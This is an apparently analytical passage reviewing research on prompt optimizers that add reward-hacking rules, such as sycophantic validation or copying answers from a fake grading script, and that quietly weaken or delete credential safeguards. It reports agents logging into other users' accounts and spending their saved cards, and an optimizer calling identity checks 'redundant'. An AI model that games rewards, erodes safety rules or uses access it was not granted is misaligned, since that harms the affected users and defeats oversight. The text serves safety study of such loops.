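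Sanitizing an optimized prompt is worthwhile only if the optimizer has also learned something useful, such as a better way to structure an answer. Otherwise one could go back to the original prompt. Biddulph and Carroll report that the optimized prompts generally contained both harmful and useful instructions, and that the legitimate gains remained after sanitizing.

Biddulph and Carroll also developed an automatic method for shortening prompts by removing the parts that don't contribute to reward. Applied to the sycophancy prompt, it removed the greeting, bold type and sample answers, but kept the sorting of users and the two opposite responses. Sanitizing the shortened prompt leaves two guidelines, one to cite psychology and the lack of scientific evidence, and one to give professional-sounding advice such as seeking therapy. Every user then gets the skeptic's answer. They combined shortening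 and sanitizing only as an illustration, not in their experiments.

The shortening method helps researchers see which instructions earn the reward. Using it to clean up a prompt for actual use would risk removing the furniture shop's postcode check as much as any other prompt compression would.

### Leftover wording

In a few cases, the executor still exploited the reward, though less often, after the sanitizing model removed the main description of the exploit. The remaining text induced the behavior indirectly. In the MMLU environment, one leftover line described the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". The line doesn't mention hints, but the executor copied the answer from the fake grading script more often when the prompt included it. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the executor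 support the user's beliefs with pseudoscience. Leftover examples of the behavior could also induce it.

These lines work because an executor not only follows explicit commands but also gives answers that fit its assigned role and vocabulary. An answer full of words about quantum devices and radio tags is much more likely to take the surveillance seriously. The optimizer had repeated its strategy in several forms, so deleting the plainest statement left the others in place.

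Biddulph and Carroll think this may not be a serious problem, since each run yields a single prompt, which a person could read carefully and question if anything looked odd. That seems right for the jargon, which looks out of place in a general assistant's instructions. The line about the logic engine is harder to catch by reading, because its effect depends on a fake script that appears in the questions and not in the prompt. They caught these leftovers by measuring how often the executor still exploited the reward, which they could do because they had planted the flaw themselves. Someone using a real metric with an unknown flaw would have to rely on reading the prompt, at least at first.

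### One harmful draft can be enough

The finished prompts show that the optimizer wrote harmful rules, but not how often. GEPA keeps the drafts that score best, so a refusal or a softened version would most likely have scored lower than a harmful draft and been discarded. Biddulph and Carroll's post doesn't mention any refusals or softened versions.

Suppose that an optimizer writes the flattery rule in only one draft in ten. If the drafts are independent, the chance that it writes the rule at least once in thirty drafts is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 0.96. The reward clearly favours that draft, so the gate is likely to accept it. The draft can then become the parent of later drafts, and the optimizer only has to copy the rule from it. Under a reward like this one, the optimizer has to leave the rule out of nearly every draft to keep it out of the final prompt.

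A commenter on the post suggested repeating the optimization with different random seeds to see whether the prompts converge. That would show how reliably the optimization ends in the exploit, but estimating the optimizer's restraint would also require reading the rejected drafts in order and counting how many proposed the rule before a draft containing it first passed the gate.

Biddulph and Carroll also propose making GEPA more effective by using reinforcement learning to improve the optimizer model itself. This could weaken whatever restraint the optimizer has. An optimizer rewarded for the scores of its prompts would come under the same pressure as the prompts, and reluctance to write high-scoring harmful rules would lower its reward.

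This is not limited to flattery. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) found in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* that optimizers aimed directly at a harm score could raise it substantially.

### Adding a harmful rule and dropping a safe one

A model willing to write "validate the believer" will not necessarily delete a sentence about postcodes, because its willingness depended on the reward. In Targeted Sycophancy, the harmful rule repeatedly earned points in a pattern the optimizer could see. Most safety clauses barely lower the score on an ordinary batch of tasks, so the optimizer gains little reward by changing them.

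A model's refusal to write the sycophancy rule also doesn't show that it would keep a prompt's safety clauses. It might still drop one, because deleting a clause doesn't require writing anything harmful.

Of the three environments, Word Chain comes closest to the removal of a safeguard. The instruction to list possible flaws was in the user prompt and GEPA rewrote the system prompt, so the optimizer could override the check but not delete it. It did override it, under a reward that penalized honest criticism. But the check protects the quality of a word game, not anyone's safety, and the optimizer may not have treated a confident tone as a problem.

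An added rule is also easier to find and undo than a deleted clause, because it stays in the prompt, where a person or a sanitizing model can remove it. A deletion leaves no text behind, and restoring the clause requires somebody to have kept it and to know why it was there.

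## Free rewriting of credential rules: deletion is rare, weakening is common

Biddulph and Carroll's optimizer added a harmful rule, and the optimizer in Zhao and colleagues' study started from a prompt with no safeguards, so neither study tested what an optimizer does with a safety rule that someone else wrote. *Masked Erosion*, by So and colleagues, comes closer to testing this. Most of its experiments delete safeguards on purpose, to see which deletions an acceptance gate lets through. In 18 loops and three GEPA runs, however, a language model received an agent's instructions with four safeguards already in them and proposed its own edits. It seldom deleted a safeguard but often reworded one so that it applied in fewer cases, especially when asked to make the agent cheaper to run.

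### Somebody else's password

The agent runs errands in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, with invented users whose accounts it can log into and change. It writes short pieces of Python code and has at most 15 steps per task. Each task comes from one user, and the agent can always look up that user's own passwords. Its prompt also includes notes with login details for several apps. In the trap tasks, the note for the app needed for the task contains another user's working password.

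*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) had already measured how agents handle such notes. When the notes held one password, someone else's instead of the user's, with no owner named, each of seven models used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Labeling the password with its owner's name didn't always prevent this. In one run, a user named Denise asked Claude Sonnet 5 to star some of her Gmail threads. The note listed Norman as the account's owner, but the model logged in as him and changed 54 of his threads. The agents also rarely checked which account they were in. After logging into the wrong one, DeepSeek looked at the profile in 12 of 98 runs.

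In *Masked Erosion*, a program rather than a language model decides whether a run counts as misuse. It flags any call beyond the login itself that uses the other person's account, and any lasting change to that account. The starting prompt has four safeguards against misuse. The table gives the share of trap runs in which DeepSeek misused a login when given only one of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it does | Misuse when it stands alone |
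|---|---|---|
| AUTH | Puts the owner's name in front of each note | 0% |
| VERIFY | Has the agent look up the user's own login and use a noted one only if it matches | 1% |
| PROFILE | Has the agent open the account page after logging in and check that the account is the user's | 42% |
| CAUTION | Allows only the user's own logins and forbids acting on anyone else's account | 17% |
| None of them | | 69% |

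PROFILE is stronger than its 42 per cent suggests. It tells the agent to open the account page, and the program counts opening somebody else's account page as misuse. When So and colleagues excluded that call, misuse with PROFILE alone fell to zero on one set of 30 trap tasks and to 5 per cent on another.

These safeguards take extra steps, and an agent limited to 15 steps can run out. VERIFY needs a password look-up, and PROFILE needs a call after every login. On two sets of ordinary tasks, DeepSeek's success rate was 10 and 12 percentage points lower with all four safeguards than with none, but on a third set it was 5 points higher.

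### Five ways of asking

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both the optimizer and the main executor. So and colleagues used five kinds of request to get new versions of the instructions from it. One asked for additional task tips, one for a full rewrite, as GEPA does, one for a consolidation of the existing text, and one for a cheaper agent. The fifth, which they call "editable norms", presumably let the optimizer edit the rules themselves. They plan to release the wording of these requests but don't print it.

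An automatic judge with information on how each safeguard works then labelled the proposals. To check the judge's labels, So and colleagues read three flagged proposals of each kind. Some proposals eroded more than one safeguard.

| Request | Proposals flagged as eroding a safeguard | PROFILE | VERIFY | CAUTION | Flags confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add task tips | 0 of 40 | | | | |
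| Rewrite in full | 8 of 50 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Consolidate | 11 of 50 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Cut cost | 12 of 50 | 11 | 6 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Editable norms | 3 of 50 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

The judge never flagged AUTH. PROFILE accounts for 28 of the 43 labels, VERIFY for 12 and CAUTION for 3.

Three hand checks per row give only a rough estimate of how many flags are correct. Even if only 37 per cent of the flags for the cost request were correct, all three flags in a random sample would still be correct about one time in twenty. The flags for the full rewrites look particularly doubtful, since two of the three that So and colleagues read were wrong. They didn't check the proposals that the judge passed, so the counts could also be too low.

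The zero for task tips is largely due to the format. A model that can only append text can't delete or reword a safeguard, but the text it adds can override one, as the tip against extra account checks did in the runs with restored safety text.

The consolidation result has an explanation unrelated to safety. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that a model asked to rewrite a long set of accumulated notes tends to shrink it drastically. In their AppWorld example, the agent's accuracy was 66.7 per cent when the notes had reached 18,282 tokens. At the next rewrite the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it scored with no notes. A model that discards that much useful advice could easily drop a safety rule too, whatever its safety training. Their method, ACE, therefore adds lessons as separate bullets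 and updates them individually. It also removes bullets that are too similar in meaning, which could delete a safeguard, because VERIFY and CAUTION both amount to using only the user's own login.

Lost detail explains the edits after the cost request less well, because DeepSeek added new detail to the safeguards it weakened.

### A check that needs a suspicion first

The original PROFILE rule requires the agent to open the account page after every login and confirm that the account is the user's before doing anything else. In one proposal for a cheaper agent, DeepSeek kept the check but required it "only when you used a note whose owner is uncertain or not clearly you". It added that passwords from the official look-up already belong to the user, "so skip that extra verification".

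The second part is sound. If the agent has just fetched Denise's password from the system that stores her passwords, it won't learn anything new from the account page. Skipping the check in that case saves a call without reducing safety.

The first part ruins the rule. Suppose the agent is working for Denise and finds a Gmail login in its notes with no name attached. If it suspects the login isn't hers, it can look up her password without opening the account page. If it doesn't suspect anything, it logs in to what turns out to be Norman's account. Under the original rule it would then have seen Norman's name on the account page and stopped, but under the new rule it has no reason to look. The check now runs mostly when the agent already has doubts, so it misses most of the agents that cause the harm.

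So and colleagues tested the reworded rule as the only safeguard on 30 trap tasks. DeepSeek misused the login in 63 per cent of runs with the reworded rule, 38 per cent with the original and 65 per cent with no safeguard, so the reworded rule gave almost no protection. The 38 per cent includes account-page calls that the original rule requires. Excluding those calls, there was no misuse under the original rule on these tasks, so the rewording probably weakened the rule more than the rise from 38 to 63 per cent suggests.

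A reviewer could easily approve this edit. Both versions mention the account page and concern ownership, and the new one seems more carefully thought out. The edit also makes no visible difference while the other three safeguards are in place, because AUTH has already put Norman's name on the note.

### What the loops kept

So and colleagues ran loops of eight generations with the request for a cheaper agent. In each generation, the gate tested up to two candidates against the current version on a batch of 40 tasks, about four of which were traps, and kept the first candidate that passed.

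Three of these loops used a greedy gate and two used a significance test. The test uses the tasks on which the two versions differ to calculate how often a version that was no better would do at least as well by luck. If the new version solves seven tasks that the old one failed and fails three that the old one solved, the greedy gate accepts it but the significance test does not, because luck alone would produce a result at least that good about 17 per cent of the time, above the 5 per cent limit.

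All three greedy loops ended with weakened safety text, but neither of the two loops that used the significance test did. Those two loops still accepted four edits, none of which weakened a safeguard. Solve rates on fresh ordinary tasks were 63 and 73 per cent with their final prompts, compared with 40 per cent with the starting prompt and an average of 60 per cent with the greedy loops' final prompts.

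Five loops are very few, though. If the gate made no difference and three of the five were weakened anyway, those three would all be the greedy ones one time in ten. Three further loops also give some evidence against relying on the significance test. In these loops, an edit had to pass the test only if a labeller had marked the edit as weakening a safeguard. Two of them accepted edits that relaxed the account check, each with a net gain of seven tasks in its batch of 40. A gain of that size passes the test as long as the new version loses no more than three tasks that the old one solved. The test screens out edits that score higher by chance, but an edit that drops a check may score higher because it saves steps.

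So and colleagues re-examined 42 edits to safety text that these loops had tested. A second judge compared each edit with its parent, and they confirmed its verdicts by hand for the accepted edits but did not check those for the rejected ones. The gates had accepted 10 of the 42 edits, and 7 of those 10 relaxed a check, in five cases by making PROFILE's check conditional or dropping it. Of the 32 rejected edits, 22 also relaxed a check. The gates therefore accepted 7 of 29 relaxing edits (24 per cent) and 3 of the 13 others (23 per cent). On this evidence *a*, the share of damaging rewrites that get through, was about a quarter, and a gate was no more likely to stop a damaging edit than a harmless one, though these figures pool different gates.

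The accepted relaxations raised the share of fresh tasks the agent solved by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 5.8 points for accepted edits that relaxed nothing and 1 point for rejected edits. One accepted relaxation lowered the share by 10 points, so acceptance still depended partly on luck.

The titles DeepSeek gave its edits are some of the most direct evidence of what it thought it was doing. In three of the seven accepted relaxations, it described the check it was removing or limiting as "redundant". It called one "Conditional post-login identity check". DeepSeek clearly knew that these were identity checks and decided that they weren't worth keeping. As long as AUTH and VERIFY worked, it was right for the time being, since DeepSeek caused no misuse under any of the greedy loops' final prompts.

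### Weakened until nothing is left

Repeated weakening can end in deletion. In the final prompts of the greedy loops and the other loops that eroded text, So and colleagues found nine eroded safeguards, of which their judge labelled five as weakened and four as removed. When they tried to extract each safeguard and test it alone on trap tasks, they found no rule left in five cases, including two that the judge had labelled as weakened.

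When run alone, the eroded versions let through 32.5 percentage points more misuse than the originals, if a missing rule is treated as no safeguard. In the cases that had a rule to test, the difference is 19.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.8 to 30.6. However, one reworded PROFILE rule did slightly better than the original, with 35 per cent misuse compared with 42 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

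The optimizer rarely deletes a check in a single edit. Over several generations, however, a check can become conditional, merge into another rule, and then drop out in a tidy-up, without any one edit that a reader would call a deletion. The final prompts with weakened text still looked safe under DeepSeek and two stronger OpenAI models. Under the much weaker Qwen3-30B, they led to misuse in 5.7 per cent of trap runs, while the starting prompt led to none.

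### GEPA without a request to save money

The cost request was arguably leading, because it gave DeepSeek a reason to target exactly the rules that use up steps. Three GEPA runs by So and colleagues remove that request. They used the published optimizer unmodified, apart from the adapter code that connects it to AppWorld, and scored only task success, with no hint about cost, length or efficiency. DeepSeek again wrote the proposals. Nothing checked them for safety, and GEPA was never given the record of misuse.

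Agrawal and colleagues designed GEPA to rewrite one part of a system at a time, in rotation. The system here had four parts: the header above the notes, the template for each note, the credential rules and an initially empty list of tips. The credential rules therefore came up for rewriting in 45 of 181 valid proposals, about as often as any other part, whether or not DeepSeek would have chosen to change them.

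The judge flagged 17 of these 45 rewrites as weakening a check. So and colleagues read all of them and found that the judge was wrong about most. Thirteen had replaced VERIFY's instruction to use a noted login only if it matches the user's own with a stricter one, to use only the logins that the official look-up returns. The judge had marked these as erosions because the original comparison was gone. The other four were all about PROFILE. One saved the result of a check for later use, one was a plain mistake by the judge, and only two relaxed anything. One of those two told the agent to avoid "extra verification calls after every login". The other told it that an account "is yours even if the app shows a different email", so the agent would ignore the mismatch PROFILE is meant to catch.

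Two real relaxations in 45 is about 4 per cent. For the full rewrites in the earlier table, the judge's rate of 16 per cent falls to about 5 if only a third of its flags were right. Both are far below the 24 per cent for the cost request, where all three checked flags were right. These rough numbers suggest that asking for a cheaper agent makes DeepSeek several times more likely to weaken a safeguard.

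GEPA rejected both relaxations, and no final prompt weakened a credential rule, but neither fact shows much. GEPA accepted 18 per cent of all proposals, so it would have rejected both about two times in three even if their content made no difference. The final prompts kept the original credential rules partly because no accepted rewrite of those rules was in a prompt with the best validation score. One of the three final prompts was the starting prompt, because no candidate had beaten it.

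### An instruction next to the password

In the other two final prompts, the note templates had become log-in instructions. Each note in the first told the agent to use the stored login whenever the task involved the owner's account. That is correct if read carefully, since a task for Denise doesn't involve Norman's account. The second more bluntly told the agent to log in as the owner "whenever needed". Its header also recommended logging in directly with the saved details, and it added about 3,000 characters of tips that began by warning about the limited number of steps.

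With DeepSeek, neither prompt caused any misuse. With Qwen3-30B, the first led to misuse in 2 of 40 trap runs and the second in 5 of 40, compared with none in 80 with the starting prompt. The misuse came from only two and three of the 20 trap tasks, respectively. So and colleagues treat the runs as a case study. They didn't test the header, the template and the tips separately, so the tips may have contributed to the misuse with the second prompt. Qwen3-30B is also a poor agent, solving about 5 per cent of ordinary AppWorld tasks.

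The earlier password study still makes the mechanism plausible. In it, So and colleagues added a general rule to the agent's instructions, telling it to use a stored login only if it belonged to the user. Misuse fell from 31 to 13 of 35 runs for DeepSeek, but only from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5. Writing the owner's name into the line that holds the password reduced misuse to 0 runs for DeepSeek and 1 for Sonnet. Text beside a password seems to influence an agent more than a rule elsewhere in the prompt, and GEPA's optimizer put its log-in instruction beside the password. Models differ in how much this matters. When So and colleagues removed a sentence inviting the agent to log in directly, misuse fell from 27 to 14 of 30 runs for Sonnet, but only from 18 to 16 for DeepSeek.

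The new templates improved results very little. On fresh tasks, the first prompt solved 35 per cent and the second 45 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the starting prompt. The final prompt that was identical to the starting prompt scored 42.5 per cent, so differences of a few points here are mostly noise.

### Restraint or the price of a step

One could argue that DeepSeek's safety training held it back to some degree. It left AUTH alone in every proposal and CAUTION in nearly all of them. It rarely deleted a rule, and in the GEPA runs it made the credential rules stricter 13 times and looser twice, although the score didn't include safety. A model with no tendency to preserve the safeguards might have cut all four as soon as it was asked to save money.

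The pattern of DeepSeek's cuts fits better with a simpler explanation, that it cut rules that required extra calls. It eroded PROFILE most, which requires a call after every login, and VERIFY second most, which requires a look-up. CAUTION and AUTH require no calls. If safety training had protected rules according to how much harm they prevent, VERIFY should have been among the least eroded, because it nearly stops misuse on its own, and CAUTION should have been eroded more. Safety training that protected rules for sounding like safety rules could explain why an optimizer might hesitate to change CAUTION, which explicitly forbids acting on other people's accounts. It would not explain why DeepSeek kept AUTH every time, since AUTH is only a name in front of a note and sounds no more like a safeguard than the furniture shop's postcode question does.

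The 13 stricter rewrites can also be explained without restraint on the model's part. VERIFY already made the agent look up the user's own login and compare the noted one with it. Once the agent has the right login, the comparison is unnecessary, and the obvious simplification is to use the login it looked up, which is also safer. The task score slightly favored this change too, since agents that work in the wrong account usually fail the task. In the password study, however, 29 runs passed the official check while acting in somebody else's account, including one in which DeepSeek bought earbuds with another user's saved card.

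The experiments don't include a neutral instruction that hurts task performance as much as PROFILE, so they can't show whether DeepSeek was restrained in changing safety rules. The paper by So and colleagues also doesn't report how often DeepSeek trimmed other kinds of instructions. DeepSeek might have cut a useless formatting step from nearly every draft, in which case weakening a safeguard in 12 of 50 would look fairly restrained.

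The optimizer was unlikely to refuse to write the log-in templates, because the notes are meant for logging in. It kept the owner's name in the template, which is dangerous if a less careful executor reads the same line while working for someone else. The optimizer would have had to anticipate that case, because its transcripts came from DeepSeek, which handled the notes correctly.

DeepSeek wrote all of these proposals, so the experiments don't show whether GPT-4.1, which added refusal rules without being asked in Zhao and colleagues' helpfulness run, or a model with heavier safety training would have protected the account check better.

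## What selection removes when deletions are planted

DeepSeek chose which safeguards to weaken in its own edits, so those loops can't show what an acceptance gate does when nothing restrains the proposals. In the other 393 loops of So and colleagues' *Masked Erosion*, a program deletes one of the remaining safeguards at random in each generation, and the gate compares the shortened prompt with its parent on a fresh batch of tasks. The paper compares this to mutation testing, in which engineers break a program on purpose to see whether its tests detect the fault.

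The design sets *p*, the share of rewrites that are damaging, to 1, so the loops measure only *a*, the share of damaging rewrites that the gate accepts. They show what selection does to safeguards that the optimizer doesn't try to protect, but they don't estimate how often a real optimizer loses safeguards.

### Masked deletions and margin

Of these loops, 78 use the AppWorld prompt, which has four safeguards against logging in with someone else's password. AUTH names the owner of each note, VERIFY compares a noted login with the user's own, PROFILE checks the account after login, and CAUTION forbids using other people's accounts. So and colleagues measured misuse under all 16 combinations of these safeguards. They call a combination protected if the executor misuses a login in at most 5 per cent of trap runs. With DeepSeek as executor, AUTH or VERIFY alone is enough to meet this threshold,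 but PROFILE or CAUTION alone is not.

A deletion is masked if the prompt is protected both before and after it. It is exposing if the prompt was protected only before. The margin of a prompt is the smallest number of deletions that would leave it unprotected:

m(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > 0.05 }

Here T is the set of safeguards in the prompt, T′ is any subset of T, h(T′) is the rate of misuse when only the safeguards in T′ remain, and |T \ T′| is the number of safeguards deleted.

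The starting prompt has a margin of 2. Deleting any one safeguard leaves AUTH or VERIFY in place, but deleting both leaves only PROFILE and CAUTION, and misuse then occurs in 5.8 per cent of runs. In one loop, the gate accepted the deletion of PROFILE, then AUTH, then CAUTION. Misuse stayed at or below 2.5 per cent throughout, so all three deletions were masked. The margin stayed at 2 after the first deletion and fell to 1 after the second. After the third, VERIFY was the only safeguard left, and without it misuse would have been 69 per cent.

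A gate that checks for harm will rarely detect a masked deletion. The new harm can't exceed the shortened prompt's total harm, which is at most 5 per cent by definition. A batch of 40 tasks contains about four traps, so inspecting all of them would reveal the deletion at most 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Deletions that left the prompt protected caused new misuse in 1.6 per cent of trap runs, compared with 42 per cent for deletions that left it unprotected. At the 1.6 per cent rate, four traps would reveal the deletion only about 6 per cent of the time.

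### The probability that a deletion passes

Since harm hardly shows, the gate's decision depends mostly on task success. On each task, the difference between the new version's result and the old one's is −1, 0 or +1. Let *g* be the true average difference over the mix of tasks in a batch, σ its standard deviation from task to task, and *n* the number of tasks. The average measured on a batch then varies around *g* with a standard deviation of σ/√n. Dividing *g* by that gives the standardized gain:

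z = g√n / σ

A greedy gate accepts any measured gain above zero. If the measured gain is roughly normally distributed, it does so with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A significance test at the 5 per cent level requires the measured gain to be about 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so it accepts with probability Φ(z − 1.645).

Suppose that a batch has 40 tasks and that the two versions get different results on one task in five.

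| True gain in task success | z | Greedy gate accepts | Significance test accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 points | 0.71 | 76% | 18% |
| 20 points | 3.16 | over 99% | 94% |

The greedy figures are slightly too high because a greedy gate rejects ties. Accounting for ties lowers the figure in the first row from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent.

So et al. borrow two terms from population genetics for the ends of this range. In drift, z is near zero and noise determines the outcome, so a greedy gate accepts a deletion nearly half the time while a significance test rejects almost all of them. In selection, deleting the safeguard actually raises task success, and both gates tend to accept the deletion. They calculate z from separate calibration runs, independently of any gate's decisions, and count a deletion as selection when z is at least 1.645.

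### Drift in the password tasks

In AppWorld with DeepSeek, all 32 possible deletions had a z between −1.1 and 1.1, so none counted as selection. The greedy gate accepted 48 per cent of the planted deletions, and the significance test accepted 4 per cent. After eight generations, five of the six greedy loops were unprotected, four of them with no safeguards left, while all six loops with the significance test were still protected. On fresh trap tasks, the greedy loops' final prompts led to misuse in 32 per cent of runs on average, compared with none for the loops with the significance test.

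The log of one greedy loop shows that the gate's decisions had little to do with the safeguards. The gate rejected the deletion of AUTH in the first generation, then accepted the same deletion from the same prompt in the second. Later, when only CAUTION was left, the gate rejected its deletion twice and then accepted it. Only the batches and random seeds differed between these attempts.

The greedy gate accepted 63 per cent of masked deletions, but it would have accepted only 36 per cent of edits that changed nothing in the same prompts, so chance does not fully explain the acceptances. The deletions brought small gains on the batches that did not carry over to new tasks. The solve rate on fresh ordinary tasks was 35.8 per cent with the greedy loops' final prompts, compared with 40 per cent with the starting prompt.

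In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) found the same churn in loops that had no safeguards. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters solved school maths problems using a prompt that another model kept editing. When no large improvement was available, a greedy gate accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72 to 100 per cent didn't help when checked on separate problems. Gates using statistical tests accepted fewer than one edit per run. When Shawn planted a harmful instruction that the optimizer could remove for a large gain, the gates using statistical tests accepted its removal and no other edits.

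That experiment shows what a good gate should do and why such a gate can't protect a safeguard. If a safety clause lowers task success enough, removing it will pass the test just as removing a harmful instruction would.

The significance test also blocks many real improvements. With 40 tasks per batch, it would have accepted an edit with a true gain of 7.5 points only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a greedy gate. This gives anyone who wants the agent to improve quickly a reason to avoid the test.

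### Safeguards that cost task success

So and colleagues ran the other 315 loops in OpsSim, a simulated operations service in which an agent clears out stale cache and lock entries. In the trap tickets, the notes suggest using a wildcard or administrator rights, which would also delete an entry still in use. Four safeguards again apply: SCOPE keeps the agent within the ticket, CONFIRM makes it ask the entry's owner before deleting, LEASTPRIV restricts administrator rights, and DRYRUN requires a trial run before any wildcard deletion.

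The effect of the safeguards on ticket solving depends on how many steps the agent is allowed. With four steps, the safeguards did not reduce the share of ordinary tickets DeepSeek solved in the calibration runs. With three, DeepSeek solved 30 per cent of ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100 per cent with none. The table also includes results for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, two stronger OpenAI models, and Qwen3-30B, a weaker one.

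| Environment | Executor | Success lost to the safeguards | Unprotected: greedy gate | Unprotected: significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | DeepSeek | 12 points | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| AppWorld | Luna | 3 points | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| OpsSim, four steps | DeepSeek | 0 points | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| OpsSim, three steps | DeepSeek | 70 points | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| OpsSim, three steps | Luna | 93 points | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
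| OpsSim, three steps | Sol | 90 points | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| OpsSim, three steps | Qwen3-30B | 100 points | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

CONFIRM is the only safeguard that is enough on its own for DeepSeek, Luna and Sol. In the three-step service, the significance test accepted 15 of 20 proposals to delete it from the full prompt. Across all planted deletions, the test accepted 9 of 292 with z below 1.645 and 46 of 92 with z above it. A more reliable test doesn't help in the second group, because the gains are real. The only remaining protection would have been an optimizer that declined to propose the deletion, and the experiment ruled that out by planting the deletions.

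In the four-step service, the safeguards did not reduce the number of tasks solved in calibration, but CONFIRM did in the two batches where it was lost. In both loops, the gate deleted CONFIRM on a batch where the prompt solved far fewer tasks with it (16 and 25 of 40) than without it (40 and 39).

### Why a larger batch deletes cheaper safeguards

To directly vary how much following CONFIRM hurts performance, So and colleagues went back to four steps and had the owner not answer on some tickets, so an agent following the rule couldn't finish them. They ran six loops at each setting they tested. The table shows how many ended unprotected, with blank cells for untested settings.

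| Success lost to CONFIRM | Greedy, 40 tasks | Significance test, 40 tasks | Significance test, 20 tasks | Significance test, 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 | 0 | | |
| 3 points | 4 | 0 | | 5 |
| 8 points | 5 | 1 | | 5 |
| 15 points | 3 | 6 | 0 | |
| 32 points | 5 | 4 | | |

The greedy loops lost protection at every score penalty for keeping CONFIRM, including zero. The loops with the significance test kept it until the penalty reached somewhere between 8 and 15 points. At 32 points, the gate accepted all four proposals to delete CONFIRM when it was the last working safeguard, so the two loops that stayed protected probably never received such a proposal.

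Batch size matters because the test accepts the deletion once the batch contains at least five tickets with silent owners. In calibration, the agent failed those tickets with CONFIRM and failed no tickets without it, so every task on which the two versions differ favours the deletion. If luck alone decided those tasks, five in a row would favour the deletion with probability 1/32, about 3 per cent, which is below the test's 5 per cent limit. For four in a row, the probability is about 6 per cent, which is above the limit.

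If each ticket independently has a 15 per cent chance of a silent owner, a batch of 40 contains five or more such tickets about 74 per cent of the time, and a batch of 20 about 17 per cent. If the safeguard lowers the score by 3.3 points, the probability of five or more affected tasks is about 1 per cent for 40 tasks and 37 per cent for 120. A larger batch makes the test more likely to detect that the safeguard lowers the score, without making the test less accurate.

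Scoring prompts on more tasks gives more accurate scores, but it also makes the deletion of safeguards that lower the score more likely, unless something besides the score protects them. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran greedy loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions and reused one set of tasks to score every version. With 16 tasks, the final prompt's score on that set was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on separate tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Using more tasks is therefore good practice for prompts that have no such safeguards.

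The 120-task results overstate the evidence. OpsSim had only 60 ordinary tasks, so those batches repeated tasks, and the test counted the repeats as new evidence. If So and colleagues had counted each distinct task once, 4 of the 10 acceptances would have been rejections. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem. None of the loops were unprotected at 20 tasks, and all six were at 40. Before any of these loops ran, a simulator had placed the break at costs of 20, 9 and 3 points for batches of 20, 40 and 120 tasks.

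### Checking for harm as well as success

In AppWorld, So and colleagues tested two versions of a veto that makes the gate check for harm too. In the first, a greedy gate also rejects a deletion if any trap task in the batch shows misuse that did not occur with the parent prompt. In the second, the gate runs each new version 120 times on trap tasks and rejects it if misuse exceeds 5 per cent or if any run shows new misuse. The table compares these with the other gates, with six loops for each. The last two columns give the results of the final prompts on fresh tasks, and the misuse figures are for Qwen3-30B, which took no part in these loops.

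| Gate | Unprotected loops | Mean final margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, veto on the batch's traps | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Greedy, veto on 120 trap runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, each safeguard removed in turn | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Significance test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

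The 120-run veto prevented every exposing deletion, but five of its six final prompts had a margin of only 1. The smaller veto detected new misuse for 14 of 18 exposing deletions but only 2 of 29 masked ones. Adding more traps to the batch didn't help with masked deletions. In the three-step service, when traps made up half the batch, the gate accepted all 17 masked deletions proposed, and none caused new harm in its batch.

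To confirm that redundancy was the problem, So and colleagues built a version of OpsSim in which exactly one safeguard blocks each kind of trap. In this version, the 120-run veto rejected all 23 of the deletions that a greedy gate would have accepted, and it kept all four safeguards in every loop. Without the veto, all six greedy loops ended unprotected. Harm checks therefore work well for safeguards that are needed now, but poorly for those that only matter if another safeguard fails.

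### The same prompts under other models

A prompt with a lower margin may do no harm, but it becomes dangerous if the remaining safeguard stops working, and something as ordinary as a change of executor can cause that. So and colleagues took the 11 distinct final prompts from the 27 main AppWorld loops and ran each 40 times on fresh trap tasks under other models. The table gives the misuse rate for five of them.

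| Safeguards left | DeepSeek | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-8B | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| AUTH only | 0% | 22.5% | 37.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| VERIFY only | 2.5% | 57.5% | 32.5% | 5% | 0% |
| CAUTION only | 0% | 45% | 55% | 2.5% | 0% |
| None | 47.5% | 60% | 45% | 60% | 70% |

Under DeepSeek, VERIFY alone worked almost as well as all four safeguards, but under Qwen3-30B it left misuse about as high as with no safeguards. Among final prompts that were still protected under DeepSeek, So and colleagues compared those from loops that used the significance test with those from loops that used other gates. Under Qwen3-30B, misuse was 0.4 per cent with the significance test and 30 per cent with the other gates. Under Qwen3-8B, the gap was 16 points (95 per cent interval 2 to 29).

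The gap was only 2.5 points under Luna and Sol, and both intervals reached down to zero. These stronger models still misused logins in 60 and 70 per cent of runs when no safeguards were left. They needed one safeguard, and nearly any one was enough, so they lost little when the loop deleted the others.

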